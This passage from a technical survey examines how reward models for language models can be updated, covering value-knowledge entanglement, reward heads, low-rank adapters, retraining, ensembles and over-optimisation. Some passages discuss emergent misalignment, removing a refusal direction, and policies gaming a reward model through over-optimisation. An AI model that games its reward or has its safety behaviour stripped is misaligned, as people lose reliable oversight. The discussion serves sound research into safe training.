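Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to biases hidden in the training data. This is not the most obvious explanation for mathematics, because worked solutions contain little about family or authority. General disturbance of shared weights could also produce the drift, and so could a change of style. Training on terse solutions may make a model's answers shorter or flatter, and a judge comparing them with a fixed reference may then choose differently even though the model's values are the same. The result is a good reason to measure values after a knowledge update, but weaker evidence about where values are stored.

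A more dramatic case is emergent misalignment, described in 2025, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on a broad range of unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well without the broad damage. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal states in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Some questions were affected more than others, and the model's internal states before fine-tuning partly predicted which ones.

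Emergent misalignment is evidence that values are linked to one another. It is weak evidence about links between values and facts, although people often cite it to show that nothing in a network is separate. If training on one kind of bad behaviour shifts many kinds together, the network may represent them through something they share. That would make values as a group easier to locate, but it would also make it harder to change one value alone. A developer who retrains a reward model to penalise reminders about reheating rice should therefore check how it scores warnings on other subjects, even if its knowledge of food safety is intact.

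### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a region of the weights that encodes only safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and extracted the main directions of the difference. If safety has its own subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations), these directions should be a good place to find it. They repeated this with models trained only for safety.

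Next they fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. For both kinds of training, these parts changed behaviour more than equally large parts from random directions. They raised mathematics scores after the mathematics training and harmfulness after the training on harmful answers. Any training seems to have a strong effect along these directions.

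The reverse operation did no better. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, hoping to remove the harmfulness and keep the mathematical ability, but both fell together. Removing the candidate directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

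They also measured how much two updates overlap, using

$$O = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top} Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering an update's main directions, and k is how many there are. The measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones; two lines at 45 degrees give 0.5. Safety training and harmful training change the same behaviour in opposite ways, so one might expect their updates to overlap most. In the models trained for safety, the mathematics update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful one did. The internal states for harmful prompts showed no region of their own either, and sometimes overlapped more with those for mathematics prompts than with those for other harmful prompts.

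These results seem to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that removing a single direction almost eliminates refusal. The overlap measure explains part of the difference. If two updates each have 100 main directions and share exactly one, with the rest perpendicular, the overlap is only 0.01, so a single important direction could go unnoticed. The two teams also examined different things. Removing the refusal direction interrupts a decision the model has already made, and the final signal for a decision can be simple even if the weights that produce it are spread throughout the network.

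Sun and colleagues' work suggests the same conclusion. They removed interfering gradients, which protected directions that mattered for other tasks without having to find where safety was stored. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence that safety can't be isolated in a linear subspace, but they don't rule out Sun and colleagues' approach or more complicated forms of separation.

### Why judging requires knowledge

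Even a fully isolated value component would need facts to work. To apply the rule "prefer answers that will not make people ill", a reward model needs the fact that rice kept for four weeks will make people ill. A small component that reads only the backbone's internal state has to get such facts from that state, as the reward head does. Designers who build separate value modules accept this dependence. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds a module to a frozen language model and uses that model's internal states as the module's input.

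One reply is to give the value component its own facts, as a separate reward model with its own backbone does, but the developer then has a second knowledge store to protect. A better reply is that some values need very little knowledge. A preference for short answers or against swear words depends on features that almost any language model has, though a preference for sound medical advice requires a lot of medical knowledge.

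The dependence also runs mainly one way. For a simple head with weights w, a small update changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx \Delta w \cdot h + w \cdot \Delta h$$

Training only the head makes the second term zero and leaves the knowledge in the backbone intact. Training only the backbone on new facts makes the first term zero, but the score can still change because the head receives a different state. Freezing the head therefore does not protect values when knowledge is updated. Something similar may explain the drift that followed training on mathematics, although the models in that experiment had no reward head.

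Suppose the internal state has one feature for a correct figure and another for a safety reminder, and the head gives them weights of 2 and 1.2. The rice answer with the reminder scores 3.2 and the plain one scores 2, the same 1.2-point gap as before. Changing the second weight to −1.2 reverses the preference, while a correct answer still scores 2 points higher than an otherwise identical wrong one. But if the reminder feature is also active for a warning about medicine doses, an answer with that warning also loses 2.4 points. The head can treat the reminder and the warning differently only if the backbone supplies a feature that distinguishes them.

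The remaining separation is between facts and the weight a system gives them. A developer can change how much a reminder counts without changing what the model knows about rice, as long as the backbone already represents the right distinctions. Often it may not represent them well enough, which would be consistent with the frozen backbone's poor results in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

### An experiment that could settle more

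The most informative test would change a network's values without changing its factual knowledge, and then do the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

For the first half, a developer would choose a candidate value component in a reward model, such as the head or a single direction, and edit only that until the model rejects the rice reminder in, say, 90% of unseen cooking pairs. The tests would then cover factual recall, the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones, and preferences about other warnings. Ordinary retraining, and training of an equally large random set of weights, should reach the same 90% for comparison. Without that matching, a weak edit would look safe simply because it had changed little. Nadaf proposes an experiment of this kind, not yet run, which would subtract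 an unwanted concept's direction v, scaled to unit length, from the head:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

The open question there is whether a policy trained on the edited reward model would lose the unwanted habit too.

In the second half, the backbone would learn a new fact without any new preference pairs, for instance that the safe limit for cooked rice is two days instead of four. If the reward model stores its preference for correct answers separately from the facts, it should then score "two days" above "four days". If it still scores "four days" higher, its preference had become attached to a particular answer.

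Success in both halves, across many facts and preferences, would be strong evidence of a usable separation between values and knowledge. If every edit large enough to reverse the preference also reduced factual recall, and by as much as training random weights did, the entanglement that Ponkshe and colleagues found between safety and mathematical skill would extend to knowledge. After any success, researchers should briefly train the network further on unrelated pairs to check that the old preference does not return.

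## Updating a reward head or adapter on a frozen model

The smallest update to a reward model trains only the head and leaves the backbone unchanged. The backbone keeps all its knowledge, but the head can still lose older preferences, or fail to learn new ones because the backbone's features lack the necessary information.

### Training only the head

The developer runs each prompt and answer through the frozen backbone once and saves the internal state. Because the backbone does not change, the saved states stay valid throughout training. Saved states of 2,048 numbers each for 10,000 pairs take up about 160 megabytes.

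The developer has to choose which layer's state to save and how to combine the states of an answer's tokens. Most reward models use the final token at the last layer. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tested alternatives on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that handle images and text. Their score is

$$s(x,y) = w \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t^{(l)}$$

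where h is the state at layer l for token t, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. With the two-billion-parameter backbone, w has 2,048 entries, and training changes nothing else.

Li and colleagues built the training pairs without having people judge them. They took captions that people had written for web images, made a worse copy of each, for instance by calling a red fence blue, and treated the original as the chosen answer. Most copies kept the original's style and length, so the head had to learn mainly from the altered fact.

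The best layer was four layers below the top in the two-billion-parameter model, six below in the four-billion one, and twelve below in the two larger models. In the four-billion model, using this layer instead of the last raised accuracy by 5.8 points, from 57.5% to 63.3%, on the five main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. This gain may be overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the layer using the same benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points.

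The pooling method also affects the score, and short training runs can be a misleading way to choose one. In short runs on saved states, using the final token worked best for three of the four model sizes, but in the one full run that compared the methods, it scored 7.5 points lower than averaging over all the answer's tokens.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published score of 65.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Training took about a thousandth as much computation as full fine-tuning.

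### The pairs determine what the head learns

With a frozen backbone and a penalty on the size of w, the training problem has a single best solution, which does not depend on where the head starts. Let z be the state of the chosen answer minus the state of the rejected one. In its simplest form, the solution given by Li and colleagues is

$$w^{*} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*}\cdot z)\, z\right]$$

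where λ sets the strength of the penalty and β scales the scores. The head is an average of the difference vectors, each weighted by the probability the head still gives to the wrong answer.

This has an awkward consequence for updates. If the new pairs are all about cooking, a direction that separates sound from unsound medical advice may never appear in their differences. The best head for those pairs gives that direction no weight, even if the old head relied on it. Starting from the old head delays the loss, because each training step moves w only along the new differences while the penalty gradually shrinks everything else. A penalty on the distance from the old head would keep the old weights as the baseline:

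$$w^{*} = w_{old} + \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*}\cdot z)\, z\right]$$

This follows from the same calculation, though Li and colleagues did not test it. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's steps, so these formulas describe real heads only roughly.

One of their experiments shows the loss. They retrained the head on a policy's own answers to image questions and captioning prompts, using labels from automatic checks. In the four-billion-parameter model, the old head scored 68.0% on VL-RewardBench. After training on 2,400 new pairs, a head started from the old one scored 69.0%, while one started from scratch scored 61.6%. In the two-billion-parameter model, heads from the two starting points ended within 0.3 points of each other, and accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 66.9% for the old head to 61.5% for the retrained one. About 70% of the new pairs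 concerned whether an answer to a question was correct, and the retrained head improved at mathematics but got worse in categories those pairs did not cover.

The retrained head was nevertheless more useful for captioning. When it picked the best of 16 captions, the rate of mentioning objects missing from the image was 5.1 points lower than for the policy's default captions. The earlier heads had brought no such improvement. But the training labels came from the same measure, so the result does not show that the captions were more accurate in other ways.

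Two quite different heads can also get similar scores on a benchmark. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate sets of altered captions, sorted by how much each alteration changed the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The second head was better at judging which answers described things not in the image (78.4% versus 72.0%), while the first was better on reasoning questions (63.4% versus 56.8%).

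Heads can pick up shortcuts as well. On the benchmark's safety and bias category, the two-billion-parameter model's head scored 99.8% and the eight-billion-parameter model's head scored 18.7%, although both had learned from the same kind of pairs. Answer length explains much of this difference. The smaller model's head tended to score longer answers lower, while the larger model's head tended to score them higher. Freezing the backbone therefore does not protect against the length bias that the rice pairs could introduce.

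### How many pairs a head needs

A head with few weights can still need a lot of data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses the case where the true preference is a weighted sum of fixed features. With d features and n preference pairs, the best achievable squared error in the score differences is proportional to d/n. Doubling the width of the internal state therefore doubles the number of pairs needed for the same accuracy.

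If only k of the features matter, the rate improves to

$$\frac{k\,\log(d/k)}{n}$$

For a state with 4,096 entries of which 50 matter, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 220. Because the formulas leave out constants, these figures show how the requirement grows, not how many pairs are needed. A practical way to exploit the difference is to penalize the absolute size of each weight, which pushes most weights to zero. Yao and colleagues report that such methods improved accuracy on preference data for language models.

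The assumption that most of the head's weights are zero is less natural for a language model's internal state than for a list of product features. A preference may depend on one direction spread over thousands of entries, so few of the weights would be zero. The theory also assumes that the features can express the preference, and more pairs will not help if they can't.

### Reweighting existing heads

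A developer who expects preferences to keep changing can prepare many heads in advance and later adjust only their weights. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, built such a set from about 550,000 preference pairs. They computed the difference vector z for each pair and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most. Each direction serves as a head, so a backbone with 2,048-number states yields 2,048 heads. The analysis does not determine which end of a direction is better, so each head can also be used with its sign reversed.

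For a new user or rule, the developer measures each head's Bradley-Terry loss L on a small set of new pairs and turns the losses into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(-L_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j)}$$

Suppose one head favours plain cooking answers and has a loss of 0.3 on the new rice pairs, while another favours reminders and has a loss of 1.2. With only these two heads, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29. The second head still pulls the total score towards reminders, because the formula reduces a poor head's influence without removing it. The update is easy to reverse because the old weights take almost no space to store.

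Luo and colleagues found that some heads matched recognisable preferences. On a reward model with a two-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, an ordinary trained head picked the more user-friendly answer 50.6% of the time and the funnier one 69.0% of the time. The best of the top 100 prepared heads reached 79.8% and 96.4%. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers used the test scores to choose the best of 100 heads for each category, and some categories had just over 80 examples. The overall gains across categories were small, and on one of the two test sets the best prepared head for a Llama backbone scored 83.9%, below the ordinary head's 85.3%.

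In the Gemma model, the same head ranked first for humour and tied for first for user-friendliness. Increasing its weight to get friendlier answers could therefore also favour jokes. The heads are mathematically distinct because their directions are perpendicular, but each head need not correspond to a separate human preference.

### Keeping the head current as the policy changes

During reinforcement learning, the policy begins to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every policy step. R2M trains only the head and a new cross-attention module, and keeps the backbone frozen.

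The module lets the reward model use the policy's own internal states. When the policy writes an answer, R2M saves its last-layer state for every token. The reward model's state for the answer then serves as a query that selects information from those saved states, and R2M mixes the result with the original:

$$h_{final} = (1-\omega)\,\hat{h} + \omega\, h$$

Here h is the reward model's ordinary state and ĥ is the version built from the policy's states. The weight ω starts at 1 and falls during training to a set minimum, so the reward model comes to rely on the new information gradually.

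R2M forms training pairs by taking several answers to one prompt and treating the one with the highest reward score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. It trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a term that spreads out the scores within each group of answers.

Huang and colleagues compared R2M with a fixed reward model and with a version that updated only the head. The first two columns of the table give win rates for chat answers on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and the third gives win rates for summaries of forum posts. All rows use RLOO to train the policy.

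| Reward model during policy training | Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Llama-3-8B, chat | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Head updated | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Head and cross-attention updated (R2M) | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the head alone helped a little with chat but hurt summaries. Replacing the policy's states with random noise in the Llama experiment cut R2M's win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states seem to supply useful information. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6% on unseen pairs from the preference dataset UltraFeedback.

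R2M makes these gains without learning any new human values. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the rice question and the reward model still favours reminders. The top-scoring answer will probably contain one, and R2M will label that answer as better, which reinforces the bias. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores cancel out on average, but a consistent bias toward reminders would not. UltraFeedback's labels come from a GPT model, so even the rise in accuracy reflects a closer match to an existing standard. To introduce a new rule, a developer would have to replace R2M's labels with new judgements of the policy's answers.

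R2M protects the reward model's backbone but not the policy, which drifted further from its starting point in these experiments than it did with the fixed reward model. Both chat models' ratings on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose slightly. This suggests that the drift did no broad harm, though such ratings could easily miss a loss of factual knowledge.

### When the frozen features are too weak

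A reward head can only use distinctions that the frozen backbone already represents. Sometimes the backbone represents a distinction only weakly, or in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

Li and colleagues found such a case with RLAIF-V, a curated set of preference pairs about images. After training on 15,000 of these pairs, the two-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench with its backbone frozen and 68.6% with the backbone trained as well, a gain of 11 points. The gain was 7 points, from 54.4% to 61.3%, on the five main categories, which exclude the one dominated by answer length.

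The frozen head had barely learned its own task and ranked only 55.1% of unseen RLAIF-V pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. With the same backbone, a frozen head ranked 92% of unseen altered-caption pairs correctly. A changed colour word is evidently easy to detect from the backbone's features, while the differences between RLAIF-V answers are harder to detect.

A larger frozen backbone recovered much of the shortfall. A head trained on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs, on top of the frozen four-billion-parameter model, scored 59.8% on the main categories, close to the 61.3% from training the whole smaller model. This supports the view that the smaller model's features were the problem, although each figure comes from a single run.

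In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) found that unfreezing made almost no difference. Their reward model scores reviewers' questions about scientific papers. Experts had annotated 572 questions for effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. The backbone was gpt-oss-20b, an open language model with about 20 billion parameters, and each criterion had its own head. The table gives average accuracy when the heads used the pooled states of the last 50 tokens.

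| Type of head | Frozen backbone | Trainable backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 65% | 67% |
| Small transformer | 72% | 73% |

The more capable head gained 7 points with the backbone frozen, while unfreezing the backbone gained only 1 or 2. With so few annotated questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain suggests that the backbone already represented much of what the experts cared about, but in a form the simple head could not use. Sharma and colleagues trained the frozen version in under 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

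The two studies differ in backbone size, type of head and subject, so neither gives a general rule about freezing. They do suggest that if a new head does poorly on unseen pairs of the kind it trained on, the developer can first try other layers and a more capable head, because neither change affects the backbone's knowledge. If accuracy stays low and more training pairs don't help, the backbone's features probably need to change.

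A head's poor accuracy still does not prove that the backbone lacks the knowledge. On a third benchmark, Li and colleagues prompted their 32-billion-parameter backbone to judge answers in words, and it chose correctly 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the head. Writing a judgement lets the model reason in several steps, while the head receives a single averaged state.

### Low-rank adapters

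An adapter lets a developer change the backbone's features without overwriting its weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training it directly would change about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

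$$4096 \times 16 + 16 \times 4096 = 131{,}072$$

trained numbers, less than 1% of the original matrix. Adapters on 64 such matrices would train about 8.4 million numbers, still thousands of times more than a simple head.

B starts at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. During training, it can respond to at most 16 independent directions in the layer's input, and an input perpendicular to all of them passes through the layer as before. This limits what a small set of preferences can disturb, but older knowledge may depend on those same directions, and every later layer receives the altered result. Unlike a head-only update, an adapter can make "four days" and "four weeks" harder to distinguish. If the developer has kept the adapter separate, removing it restores the original model exactly.

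In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) used adapters to update reward models for robots. They began with a simulated robot arm that had learned to close a drawer. The new preference was for closing it from the right. The training data were 200 comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, which a program labelled with an error rate of about 10%.

After the researchers fine-tuned the whole reward model on these comparisons, it gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations. A policy trained on those scores learned to avoid the left side of the drawer but could fail to close the drawer, for instance by pushing the table from the right. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting, in which the new preference overwrites the reward for the original task.

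FLoRA keeps the old reward model fixed and trains only rank-16 adapters. The table compares it with full fine-tuning, SURF and co-training. SURF creates additional training examples from the existing data, while co-training adds the new comparisons to the original training data. Higher scores are better, so a negative style score is better the closer it is to zero.

| Method | Original task, 200 comparisons | Style, 200 | Original task, 400 comparisons | Style, 400 |
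|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3,506 | −126 | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2,432 | −29 | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,971 | −18 | 3,412 | −10.7 |

At 200 comparisons, FLoRA preserved the original task best on average but learned the new style less well than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning's good style score means little by itself, because a robot can avoid the left side without closing the drawer. At 400 comparisons, FLoRA did better than fine-tuning on both measures. The drawer experiment alone is weak evidence, because the 200-comparison results for the original task varied widely over five runs (±927 for FLoRA and ±854 for fine-tuning).

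The result was clearer on a button-pressing task. With 200 comparisons, FLoRA scored 1,044 on the original task, while fine-tuning scored 210. FLoRA also had the better style score.

The researchers then tested the methods on physical robots. In one test, the new preference was to close a drawer slowly. The robot pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.58 centimetres with FLoRA, 1.40 with SURF and 0.05 with fine-tuning, and it moved most slowly with FLoRA. It didn't close the drawer completely with any method, because the drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. In another test, a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person had to stay on one side of them. It succeeded in 65% of trials with FLoRA, 75% with SURF and 10% with fine-tuning, but it nearly collided with something in 40% of the SURF trials and 10% of the FLoRA trials.

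FLoRA's reward models were small networks with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained only on robot behaviour. They had no general knowledge of language to lose, so the experiments provide evidence about protecting older preferences but little about protecting facts. The adapters also reduced the number of trained parameters only modestly. A rank-16 adapter on a 256-by-256 matrix has 8,192 parameters, one-eighth as many as the full matrix. Marta and colleagues caution that adapters, even high-rank ones, may not be enough when an update requires large changes to the model, and that the best rank may depend on the task.

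## Retraining the whole reward model

Sometimes a new preference depends on distinctions that a frozen backbone represents too weakly and an adapter cannot add. The developer then has to train the backbone along with the head, which risks losing both the earlier preferences and the knowledge needed for judging. Old preference pairs can protect the earlier preferences but are less effective at preserving the knowledge, which may need its own training loss.

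### Continuing or starting again

A developer can keep training the current reward model on the new pairs, or go back to the original checkpoint and train on old and new pairs together. With 100,000 old pairs and 5,000 new ones, each pass through the data takes 21 times as much compute after a restart. A restart also requires the old pairs, which not every developer has kept.

Continued training takes less compute, but the result depends on the order of training. In the DPO experiment from *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, after training on harmlessness, the model favoured the more helpful answer in only 38.1% of helpfulness pairs. Later training on helpfulness raised this to 57.8% but weakened the preference for harmless answers. Marta and colleagues saw a more severe case in their drawer experiment, where a few hundred new comparisons spoiled the reward for the original task.

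A restart avoids the order effect because the network is trained on all the pairs in one shuffled set, and any pairs the developer has deleted don't affect the new model. However, the head usually starts from random weights again, which can distort the features, as Kumar and colleagues described, unless the developer first trains the head alone.

Replay is a compromise in which the developer continues from the current model but mixes a sample of old pairs into the new training data. It takes less training than a full restart, but it protects only the preferences the sample covers.

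### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and policy training four times. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a judge labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. The judge was a "gold" reward model, a seven-billion-parameter model whose scores stood in for human opinion. The reward models in training had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

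The researchers can use the gold judge to measure over-optimisation, which occurs when a policy's score under the trained reward model rises while its gold score falls. They compared several options for each of three design choices.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest pairs only; equal samples from every round; all pairs pooled | Pooling worked best |
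| Reward signal | Newest reward model; mean or minimum of all reward models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Latest policy; a blend of earlier policies; the original policy | The original policy was the most robust |

After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When the policy was restarted each round, the gold score stayed positive in the fourth round under all three ways of handling the data. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

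By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the others. Wolf and colleagues attribute its advantage to that size, so the result doesn't show that old pairs are valuable in themselves. A fairer test compares a set sampled equally from every round with a same-sized set of only the newest pairs. In that test, the older data helped only slightly.

Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which policy training favours. In every round, the mismatch between the trained reward model and the gold judge grew again as the policy moved further from its starting point.

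These results come from very small models and a simulated judge whose preferences never changed. Every reward model also restarted from the same checkpoint, so none had earlier preferences to forget. The experiment supports collecting fresh pairs and keeping the old ones, but it doesn't show whether continuing to train the current reward model would have done worse.

### Pooling in a deployed system

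Meta used a similar cycle at a much larger scale for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that start from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and learn from all the preference data collected so far. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the reward models ranked correctly in four batches from late 2024. In these pairs, annotators judged replies in finished conversations.

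| Newest batch used in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Accuracy on old batches barely moved as new ones arrived. Accuracy was much lower on batches the model had not yet seen, so training on the older pairs alone would not have been enough. Nie and colleagues credit the retention to annotation guidelines that they kept almost unchanged, which stopped the batches from contradicting one another and made this a favourable case for pooling.

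Version 12 was over-optimised against the reward model, even though retention was good. Its reward-model win rate reached 70.7% on user conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta afterwards treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the user and internal win rates, as a warning of over-optimisation.

Pooling gives old and new pairs equal weight, but a developer can also reduce a pair's weight as it ages. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) tested this on systems in which several language models work together. A decay factor of 1 samples all rounds equally, and a factor of 0 uses only the current round. If the factor is 0.5 and applies once for each round of age, then after four rounds the newest data makes up 53% of the sample and the oldest 7%. The method with a separate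 reward model did best with a factor above 0.5 in all four task domains, while the DPO method did best between 0 and 0.2 in most of them. The paper's explanation is that a reward model needs varied data to represent preferences fully, whereas DPO benefits more from a high share of good answers.

### Combining several reward models

Instead of pooling data, a developer can keep several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same pairs, varying only the head's random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

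$$R_{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{unc} = R_{mean} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose five reward models score two answers. The poor answer gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, the last because that model has a flaw, while the good answer gets 2.5 from all five. The poor answer has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.5. The good answer ranks higher if we use the minimum score, 2.5 to 1.9, or if we subtract the variance times λ from the mean, 2.5 to 1.0 with λ at 0.5.

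Coste and colleagues used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

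An ensemble of five reward models takes roughly five times as much compute to run as a single model, and it can't correct an error that all five share, such as a length bias learned from the training pairs.

Wolf and colleagues instead combined reward models from different rounds. With 70 million parameters, neither the mean score nor averaged weights clearly beat the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Averaging the weights produces a single network that is no more expensive to run than one of the originals:

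$$\bar{\phi} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i$$

For linear heads on one frozen backbone, this gives exactly the mean score. In a deep network, the result can differ from the mean score because the output is not a linear function of the weights.

### Protecting the backbone's language ability

The text loss from Yang and colleagues is meant to protect knowledge that replaying old preference pairs does not. Their design, called the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the word-predicting layer that developers normally remove and places the reward head beside it. Both read the same internal states, and training minimises

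$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{reward} + \alpha\,L_{text}, \qquad L_{text} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y_c|x)\right)$$

where π(y_c|x) is the probability that the word-predicting layer gives to the chosen answer. To predict "days" rather than "weeks" in an answer about rice, the backbone has to keep internal states that distinguish the two.

The idea came from a hypothetical policy that exploits the reward model as far as a KL penalty allows. Under certain assumptions, training the reward model against that policy adds terms to the loss, including one that raises the probability of chosen answers. GRM then replaces the hypothetical policy with the word-predicting layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

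The table adds results with 8,000 pairs to the earlier comparison on HHH-Alignment.

| Training pairs | Frozen backbone | Ordinary training | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training did worse than freezing the backbone on unfamiliar data, but better on familiar data (66.1% against 62.2%). The distortion argument predicts this result, which matters because many updates are this small. GRM did best at every dataset size. It also beat the mean score of three ordinary reward models, which reached 72.2% with 40,000 pairs and 76.8% with 400,000.

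In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the backbone through rank-32 adapters. They also trained every weight of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model built from the same base model and data.

The text loss needs only a small weight, α. The default was 0.01, and both 0 and 0.1 gave worse results on unfamiliar data. The choice of text matters when pairs are scarce. With 40,000 pairs, applying the loss to general pretraining text instead of the chosen answers gave 74.5% on HHH-Alignment, 4.2 points below standard GRM. With 400,000 pairs, the difference was only 0.6 points.

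These tests are indirect evidence that GRM preserves knowledge, because they measured how well the models ranked answers, not how many facts the backbone could still recall.

Later work supports the general approach with a more direct constraint. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, propose ANCHOR, which penalises the distance between the reward model's internal states and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each answer, the penalty is

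$$D = \frac{1}{dT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t - h_t^{ref}\right\|^2$$

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and d is the width of the state. The developer discards the frozen copy after training.

Le and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller ones, then tested them on preference datasets the models had not seen. Models trained without the penalty often did well on familiar data but transferred unreliably. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of gains on familiar and unfamiliar data. It still failed in some cases. One Qwen model trained with ANCHOR was 2.6 points less accurate on an unfamiliar helpfulness dataset than the small model that had labelled its training data. Le and colleagues did not compare ANCHOR with GRM, so it is unclear which protects a backbone better.

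### One network that writes and scores

GRM keeps the word-predicting layer only to protect the reward model. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) uses both outputs in a design called Direct Preference Heads, where a single network writes several candidate answers and a reward head picks the best one. A new preference can therefore affect which answer users see without reinforcement learning.

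The network had 551 million parameters. Its training combined a reward loss with a cautious form of DPO, plus a penalty on how far the weights moved from their values before preference training:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left\|\theta - \theta_{ref}\right\|^2$$

On seven tests of common sense, the network averaged 53.0% before preference training. Afterwards it averaged 57.1% when it used its word probabilities to choose answers and 60.2% when it used the reward head. Preference training evidently did not damage this ability, but the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, so the scores are weak evidence about knowledge the training did not cover.

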